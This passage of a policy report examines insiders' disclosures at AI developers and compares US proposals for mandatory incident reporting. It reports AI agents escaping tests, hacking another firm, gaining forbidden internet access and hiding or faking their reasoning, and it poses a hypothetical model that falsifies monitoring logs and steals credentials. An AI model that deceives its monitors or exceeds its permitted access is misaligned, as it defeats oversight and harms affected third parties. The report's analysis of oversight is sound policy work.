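| June 2024 | 13 staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Public | Contracts that discourage criticism | Conduct |
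| July 2024 | Unnamed OpenAI insiders | Securities regulator | Contract terms on contacting officials | Conduct |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler, formerly OpenAI | Public | None | Judgement |
| January 2026 | OpenAI safety executive | Company; press reports later | A dispute over a product launch | Conduct |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Public | None | Judgement |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Public | None | Judgement |
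| September 1, 2026 | Unknown source | The Information | A technique that makes Astra show less of its thinking | Model |
| September 4, 2026 | People familiar with the matter | Reuters | OpenAI had known about DSEwiki for weeks | Conduct |
| September 8, 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Public | What colleagues fear | Judgement |
| September 29, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees | Executives, then the New York Times | Executives set aside a warning about monitoring | Conduct |
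| October 2026 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI | Company, then public | A dispute over outside access and readable reasoning | Conduct |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | Public | No known colleagues from aviation or nuclear safety | Conduct |
| November 4, 2026 | Five people | Reuters | Security complaints going back to before ChatGPT | Conduct |
| November 24, 2026 | More than two dozen sources | Axios | Unreleased models hide or fake their reasoning | Model |

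Nine of the 15 cases produced facts about company conduct, four produced judgements of danger, and two produced claims about a model. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Robinson's essay was mostly judgement, and counting it that way would make the split eight, five and two.

Neither of the claims about models came with enough detail for an outsider to check it. No insider in the table revealed how much compute a training run had used, when it began, or how often a model misbehaved during it. Developers have published far more of this kind of information. OpenAI reported that Astra followed arbitrary rules about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, and Anthropic admitted that its scoring code had received a model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. On this record, whistleblowing is a fairly good source on how companies behave but a poor one for technical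 information.

### Why technical facts rarely get out

Many employees don't know the relevant facts. Coxon worked on pretraining, which mostly produces quantities such as prediction error. Transcripts of a model cheating or hiding something accumulate later, during reinforcement learning and testing. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board did not spread beyond the on-call staff.

Tighter security further reduces the number of people who know enough to speak out. Developers have good reason to guard their model designs, and under Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access", employees are not supposed to share model architectures with them. If 20 people know about an alarming result, and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking out within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the company restricts the result to five people,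 the chance falls to about 10%. The real chances are unknown, and people influence one another, but safety advocates who want tighter security for models should expect fewer leaks about them.

The insiders who speak out are not a random sample. Of the 15 cases in the table, 14 involve OpenAI and none involves Meta or xAI. Yet Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems. Their staff's silence may reflect a different office culture or less interest from reporters.

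Insiders also tend to speak late. The New York Times described the two employees' emails 78 days after Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents. If the employees had sent the emails to an official at the same time as to executives, someone outside the company could have asked about monitoring before the attack. People choose when to resign for personal reasons, and those who stay to fix a problem usually keep quiet about it while they try.

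Money can also affect when insiders speak out. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and shares there vest only after six, so he gave up equity he would soon have earned. Few people with several years' worth of shares will do the same. Since Anthropic went public, some employees also have to consider the share price. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* mentions that the shares slipped below their offering price in early trading on the day of the Axios report. It doesn't claim that the report caused the drop, but an employee weighing a disclosure might well worry about having that effect.

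Fear of dismissal deters employees from speaking up even when nobody can prove retaliation. Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. OpenAI says that its staff debate safety every day, often critically. Because Korbak has a grievance and OpenAI has a reputation to protect, a survey of whether employees know and trust the reporting channels would be much better evidence than either statement. Employees also have an older reason for distrust, because the inquiry into Sam Altman's brief removal in 2023 gave them no way to share information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer.

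Anonymity protects the source but makes the claim harder to check. Reporters can partly make up for this by finding several sources or seeing documents, as the New York Times did. To check a claim about a model's behaviour, an outsider would also have to know which snapshot the developer tested, what instructions it had, whether the safeguards were on and how many attempts there were. Few anonymous sources could supply all of that without revealing who they are.

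A detailed disclosure can also do damage. An account of how agents escaped a test could help someone repeat the escape, and a description of a new model design could help a competitor copy it. Pachocki worried that The Information's story might start an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If he is right, a leak meant to warn people about opaque models could lead to more of them. Balesni says he removed company secrets from his proposal before showing it to Greenblatt and had permission to talk to him. That is a sensible way to consult an outsider, but it only works if the employer gives permission.

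### Evidence from fraud cases and aviation

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

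Those percentages cover only detected frauds. In later work, the same economists estimated that about two-thirds of frauds at large companies go undetected. If both results applied to the same set of frauds, employees would have exposed roughly 6% of the total (0.17 × 0.33).

Employees expose more wrongdoing when the employer is the victim. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and 52% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 22%. A company wants to hear that someone is stealing from it, but may not want to hear that its tests are unsafe when it is about to launch a product.

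Neither figure predicts how many dangerous training results AI staff will expose. Fraud breaks the law, usually leaves a trail in the accounts, and may earn the whistleblower a reward, whereas a model that deceives its monitors during training may break no law, and reporting it normally pays nothing. But some AI researchers think their employer might help to end humanity, which few fraud examiners think of theirs. AI researchers can also find other well-paid work more easily than most people who report fraud, which should make them readier to speak. The gap between healthcare and other industries is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that rewards can change how many people come forward.

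Robinson wants AI companies to recruit from fields such as aviation, which collects the kind of information that AI whistleblowers rarely provide. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports of hazards and mistakes, most of which harmed nobody. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator will often waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. But people choose what to report, so the number of reports can't show how often something goes wrong. Airlines and pilots must also report accidents and certain serious incidents through a separate process, whether or not they report them to NASA.

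### Exposing a false or missing report

A company can file an incomplete report and still comply with a reporting rule. Usually only an insider can point out what is missing, and the record of insiders speaking up is much more encouraging. The researchers who found the agents' posts on DSEwiki could only infer that OpenAI knew about them, but insiders told Reuters that it did.

Until the New York Times reported the emails to OpenAI's executives, readers of the company's August report on the Hugging Face attack could not have known that employees had warned about monitoring and that executives had put the schedule first.

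An insider can expose an omission from a company's report without revealing anything dangerous. She could tell an attorney general that a security tool raised an alert on a particular date and that the report doesn't mention it. Investigators could then demand the alert log. She wouldn't need to understand the whole training run or copy any transcripts. This only works if officials can obtain the records, and it works best if the company has made a statement that the records could contradict. If a developer has no duty to report and has said nothing, an insider can reveal that it stayed silent, but it may not have broken any law.

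Staff can also change what a company does before officials get involved. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that public and internal criticism works on AI companies because many of their staff want to do the right thing and the companies are afraid of losing them. Leike's team never got its compute, and the two employees say their emails achieved nothing, so private criticism does not work reliably. Coxon resigned very publicly, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slower development.

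After the Axios report in November, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. In sworn testimony, in a closed session if necessary, those employees could name the models and give the test results that the anonymous sources left out. Congress could then ask the companies for the matching records.

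## Proposals for mandatory reporting

Congress can question employees and demand records once it knows something has gone wrong. A standing duty to report would let officials learn of problems without an employee having to risk their job. Members of Congress, research groups and two developers have made proposals. The proposals differ most over which events a developer should have to report and whether states could still require their own reports.

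### What should set off a report

A reporting duty can begin when a training run starts or passes a compute threshold, when the developer finds a dangerous capability, when a model behaves alarmingly, when an accident nearly happens, or when someone is harmed.

Officials receive notice of a training run or its compute early, and can check it against hardware records. If the compute threshold for reporting is too low, universities and small companies have to file notices about ordinary models. If it is too high, a developer can stay below it by training more efficiently, or by distilling a larger model whose operations don't count toward the total.

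Under a capability trigger, the developer reports what a model can do, such as exploiting software flaws, before that ability has been used to harm anyone. Nearly every new frontier model is better at exploiting software flaws than the last, so a loose definition of a reportable capability would produce a routine notice with each release. A strict definition would exclude a model that can carry out most of an attack but needs an expert for the rest. An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

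A rule that requires companies to report certain model behaviour can easily produce too many reports. The upper limit of Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 5 is 100 unauthorised actions per million completions. At that rate, a company that monitored 10 million completions a day and had to report every unauthorised action would file 1,000 reports a day, most of them trivial. If the law covers only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, as California's does, the company may never have to file a report.

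Near misses are hard to define because almost any failed attempt could count as one. Under a narrow definition, a company could treat each one as proof that its safeguards worked and not report it. Actual harm is easier to define, but waiting for it delays reporting. A low harm threshold would cover every brief outage an agent causes, while a high one would let a company stay silent after its agents break into another firm's servers.

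*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, recommends basing policy on modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as on observed harm, which supports the earlier triggers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting duty "fully hinges" on the meaning of "serious incident". A narrow definition is also hard to correct later, because officials don't hear about the events it excludes.

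### Contents, deadlines, recipients and penalties

To judge how serious an event was, an official needs the technical details that anonymous sources usually leave out. But if the law demands all of them at once, the company will spend weeks on the report, and anyone who steals it may learn how to repeat the attack. Most proposals therefore let the company file a short report first and add details later.

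A very short deadline forces the company to guess, and officials who receive many false alarms may stop paying attention. With a long deadline, the incident may be over before the report is due. The start of the period matters as much as its length, and New York and Illinois handle this fairly well by starting it when the company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

If the reports go to a single office, they are useful only if that office has the staff to understand them and the will to act. Sending them to many offices makes leaks more likely. Publishing them in full would make companies write less and could help attackers, but keeping them completely secret would stop outsiders from learning whether officials did anything. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that government and companies should share more with the public about incidents,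 citing the Hugging Face attack (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Without verification, officials must rely mostly on the company's word. But giving inspectors unlimited access would create a new way for secrets to leak, and few people are qualified to do the work. Penalties are also hard to set. A small fine gives companies little reason to report, while a huge fine for late reporting gives them a reason not to look for problems if they have no duty to monitor.

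### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill grew out of their 269-page discussion draft, which Roll Call covered in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill cuts the deadline for companies to report an incident from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours.

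The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) reuses most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of the four kinds. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters and any loss of control of the model. The deception category keeps California's wording, including its exemption for tests and its requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk.

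The bill doesn't define loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the term to include any escape from a test environment and recommends that the sponsors write that into the text. A company could argue for a narrower definition using the test that OpenAI's John Lindsay mentioned in California, since an agent that escapes to get a better score is arguably still pursuing its given objective.

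The table compares the Frontier Act with the AI Incident Reporting Act, a shorter House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

| | Frontier Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those the Commerce Department designates, mainly by capability |
| Trigger | Access to parameters, loss of control, some deception, catastrophic harm | Alarming behaviour, dangerous capabilities, threats to parameters, some near misses |
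| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use; officials may add more | What happened, when the developer found out, known causes and safeguard failures, risks to the public |
| Deadline | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 7 days from knowledge or a reasonable belief; sooner if the danger is imminent or ongoing |
| Recipient | A new under secretary of commerce; police in the most urgent cases | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders |
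| Publicity | Confidential; anonymised yearly figures go to Congress and the president | Confidential; exempt from public-records laws |
| Verification | Outside audits, with closer checks on the largest developers | Subpoenas, sworn testimony and inspection of records |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

The daily penalties are a large change from SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. If a company concealed an incident for 60 days, and each day counted, it could owe $60 million under the Frontier Act. With a one-in-20 chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $3 million. That is still little for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it is 60 times the expected fine if the company faced a single $1 million penalty at the same odds.

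The Frontier Act applies these penalties to every frontier developer, so the start-up with $5 billion in funding and no sales could be penalised for ignoring the incident rule. It still wouldn't have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal-use risk, because the "large" category requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill therefore closes only part of the loophole that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* credits it with closing.

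The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for internal use, and report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The under secretary would also get unredacted copies of the documents that developers publish with redactions, which no state official routinely receives. But the bill would protect a licensed verifier from nearly all lawsuits if a model it approved causes a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be thorough.

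Canary's commentary says the reporting office "has no detectives" because the bill gives it no power to issue subpoenas. This criticism is fair for most developers, but for the very largest, the under secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident and read the supporting evidence. The commentary also finds that the bill provides no money for the new office and no whistleblower protection, though the June draft had a strong section on such protection.

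The Frontier Act would not require developers to announce training runs. Large developers would register, but would list only owners, addresses and contacts. The under secretary could raise but not lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, even though greater efficiency is the best reason to lower it.

After mid-September, the House had only one working week left before its election break, according to WLRN. The bill had still not passed in November, and it will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

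### The "catch-it-early" bill

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make companies report attempts to evade human oversight. In September, Merken and Scarcella reported for Reuters that the sponsor of a federal proposal called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". They didn't name the bill, but their description fits Moran's. PYMNTS, relaying an earlier Reuters story, also reported that Moran saw his bill as an early-warning mechanism.

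The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to requiring what the state laws leave out. Developers would have to report when a covered model tries to deceive its evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access, even if nobody is hurt and the behaviour doesn't raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Moran's exemption for tests is narrower than California's. It applies only if a test designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model wasn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI would have found it hard to use this exemption for the Hugging Face attack, and harder still for the training run in May.

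OpenAI staff saw the forbidden internet access around May 26. If the bill had been in force and covered the model, OpenAI would have had to report the access by around June 2, more than five weeks before the break-in. Officials might not have acted on the report, but they could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents before the company resumed hacking tests on July 7.

The developer would also have to report certain capabilities, including the ability to help with large-scale hacking or weapons of mass destruction, or to speed up AI research without prompting. OpenAI would probably have had to report GPT-6 Astra, rather than notifying the White House voluntarily as it did in August.

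A near miss is reportable only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck or a victim's quick reaction, prevented it. This limits the number of reports but excludes a case in which four of five safeguards failed and the last one worked. The attempt might still be reportable as alarming behaviour.

In return for candour, the bill limits what governments can do with a report. They couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for violations of the reporting law itself. They could use it to prevent a risk to public safety, but these provisions could conflict. If five companies reported the same dangerous fault, a rule to fix it would both prevent a risk and regulate the companies that reported it. Prosecutors could still act on evidence they obtained independently.

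Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the AI Incident Reporting Act because it gives the government information "without dictating how companies innovate", according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, with Moran as its only sponsor. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

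### Duties of care and liability

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The main dispute is over who would run the safety tests.

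Merken and Scarcella report that one version would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence of their precautions. But an official who doesn't know that a model has been deceiving its monitors may not think to ask about it. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The article mentions no reporting duty. A lawsuit could force a company to hand over its records, but only after somebody had traced an attack to that company.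 On November 9, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described the bill as pending.

This kind of liability could discourage testing, because a test that finds hacking ability also proves that the company knew about it. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces the problem, since a court could find that a careful company would have tested. A reporting law that limits how officials use the reports, like Moran's, would work fairly well alongside the liability bill.

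Several other bills touch on disclosure:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the Democrat Ted Lieu in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to restrict or shut down a model. It would also require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).
- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want developers to give the government detailed information before deployment, including a model's data, parameters and architecture, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. In September they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).
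- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make testing before deployment compulsory but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
- H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary federal programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, as House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises it.

The voluntary schemes would help researchers who find a flaw and don't know whom to tell, but would do much less to get information from a company that prefers not to disclose it.

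### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get round a company's internal security controls.

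The proposal would fill a gap, because it covers unfinished models and requires the company to look for problems. It had not been adopted when Engadget reported it. The passage that Engadget quotes mentions monitoring, but not a report, who would receive it or when it would be due. The proposal's definition of a serious incident fits the Hugging Face incident well, but probably not the DSEwiki one, where the agents mostly wrote on pages that anyone could edit. The definition would not cover a model that deceived its developer without reaching anyone else's computers.

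Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026 and reportedly includes 72-hour alerts. Wiblin opposes the bill and focuses on the power to stop a dangerous model. To use it, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a single federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

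The Frontier Act would let the secretary act first, with a provisional order that also lasts up to 45 days, and a court could normally review it only after a final order. A company could therefore lose weeks of work to a mistaken or politically motivated order, whereas under the draft a dangerous model could keep running while the government argued its case. An early incident report would be more useful under the draft, because officials would need evidence before they could act.

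### Proposals from researchers

Researchers made similar suggestions well before the 2026 incidents. In an article on building an early-warning system, CSET (2024) urged Congress to write into law the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Doing so would have kept the duty in force after Trump revoked the order, but Congress didn't act. The closest equivalent now in force is the EU's requirement to give notice of a large training run. Moran's bill would restore the duty to report capabilities but not the duty to give notice of a training run.

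Researchers have also pressed for disclosure of internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites that work. California now requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and the New York and Illinois laws and the Frontier Act have similar provisions. None requires notice on the day a company starts using a model internally, so officials may learn about the risk up to three months later, and only from the company's own assessment.

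The Federation of American Scientists wants the federal government to track AI incidents itself. It points out that existing databases rely mainly on press reports, which probably capture a small fraction of incidents. The state laws have created official channels for incident reports, but these may receive very few because the laws' definitions are narrow.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes borrowing from aviation, which keeps its confidential reporting system separate from investigation. A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can demand evidence. Moran's limits on the use of reports resemble those of aviation's confidential reporting system, but his bill gives one department the power both to collect reports and to punish companies that don't file them. A developer's staff might be more candid with an office that had no enforcement role.

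No US law has adopted confidential near-miss reporting for frontier AI. The federal government tried the investigative half of such a system in cybersecurity, creating the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. The board produced a respected report on an attack on Microsoft's email service, but it had no subpoena power and no law of its own to protect it. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies.

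### An invented case

Suppose a very large developer is training a model in a run that will use 2 × 10^26 operations. On Monday, March 1, 2027, after 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the model falsifies the logs that its monitoring software reads. It then bypasses a network filter and uses a stolen password to read private files on a university's server. Nobody is hurt. At nine o'clock on Wednesday, March 3, the developer's engineers work out what happened.

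The table shows what follows under existing rules and under each proposal, if it had already become law and the agencies were ready.

| Rule or proposal | Who must be told | Latest date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Probably nobody; otherwise the Office of Emergency Services | March 18 | Whether the deception shows a greater catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois | Probably nobody; otherwise the state offices | March 6 | The same |
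| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, if the developer has signed | March 8 | Whether the AI Act covers the model and the breach is serious |
| Frontier Act | Under secretary of commerce | March 6 | The meaning of "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | March 10, or sooner if the danger continues | Whether the department has designated the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nobody | None | Whether it covers a model with no outside users |
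| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Nobody, unless the government asks | None | There is no published text |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody | None | The developer could still face a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Unspecified; perhaps the Office of Emergency Services | March 18, if SB 53's deadline applies | Whether monitoring leads to a report |
| Anthropic's draft | Reportedly an alert, to an unspecified recipient | March 6, if the event qualifies | What sets off an alert |

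The entry for the AI Kill Switch Act relies on Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill's list of dangerous behaviour includes hiding actions from monitoring systems, which matches the case exactly. But the bill applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and a model still in training meets neither condition.

If the model had escaped after 6 × 10^25 operations, the Frontier Act might not apply, because it repeats California's "was trained" wording. Moran's bill would apply at any point in training if the Commerce Department had designated the model. Defining coverage by capability has this advantage, although the department would have to know about an unfinished model to designate it.

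Neither House bill would make the developer tell the university. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but a university might not notice that someone had read a few files with a valid password. A duty to warn the affected party within a day or two would place little burden on the developer, and it would let the university change the password before anyone used it again.

The public would probably learn nothing either. Moran's bill requires no public account, and the Frontier Act would produce only anonymised totals, which would reach Congress by January 2028.

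### Whether federal law should replace state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the most divisive part of these proposals. The Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

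The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill would displace existing state laws. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. Moran's bill doesn't preempt state reporting duties, but it would stop states from using the federal reports to regulate the developer.

California would gain from the exchange in some ways. The Frontier Act covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 and carries much larger penalties. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. Developers would need to learn only one definition and one deadline. But states could no longer go further if federal officials enforced the law weakly or Congress failed to update it.

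The bill's ban on state duties also has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The under secretary would then have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports, and companies would have at least a year to publish frameworks. A company could therefore stop reporting to California months before it had to report to Washington. The drafters could fix this by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that nothing in the bill would revive the state disclosure rules if a court struck down the federal ones.

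Wiblin criticises Anthropic's draft more sharply. He writes that it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He says this would undo most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The leaked text also lists states' power to halt a dangerous model, but doesn't connect it to the clause that overrides state law. He suspects a drafting error, and suggests letting state attorneys general go to the federal court as well.

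Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Wiblin reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceded it could have handled the matter better and blamed communication. By this account, the rewritten version would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but not halt training themselves. Wiblin thinks part of the design is justified because some officials in the Trump administration are hostile to Anthropic and might use broad powers to extract political concessions. That is a reason for court oversight of the commerce secretary's powers over the company, but it doesn't explain why California should have to stop collecting incident reports.

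The draft is also in tension with Anthropic's earlier support for SB 53, which it backed because a legal minimum would stop competition from eroding disclosure. A federal minimum could do the same, but only if it were at least as demanding as the state laws it replaced.

Twenty organisations and five individuals took the opposing view in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that leaves states free to add requirements. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The letter was aimed at the Senate talks and doesn't mention Anthropic's draft. The signatories complain that companies have not been open about incidents with unreleased models, but their minimum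 demands don't include a duty to report such incidents.

OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 met a similar objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would assess companies. Congress could end the state duties immediately, but building their intended replacement would take years.

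Some on the right also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A reporting bill might therefore get more votes without preemption.

Congress could spare companies duplicate paperwork without banning state laws. Illinois already lets developers follow an equivalent federal law in place of its own, and California and New York could do the same. Companies would then file one report, and each state could still require more if the federal rules proved weak.
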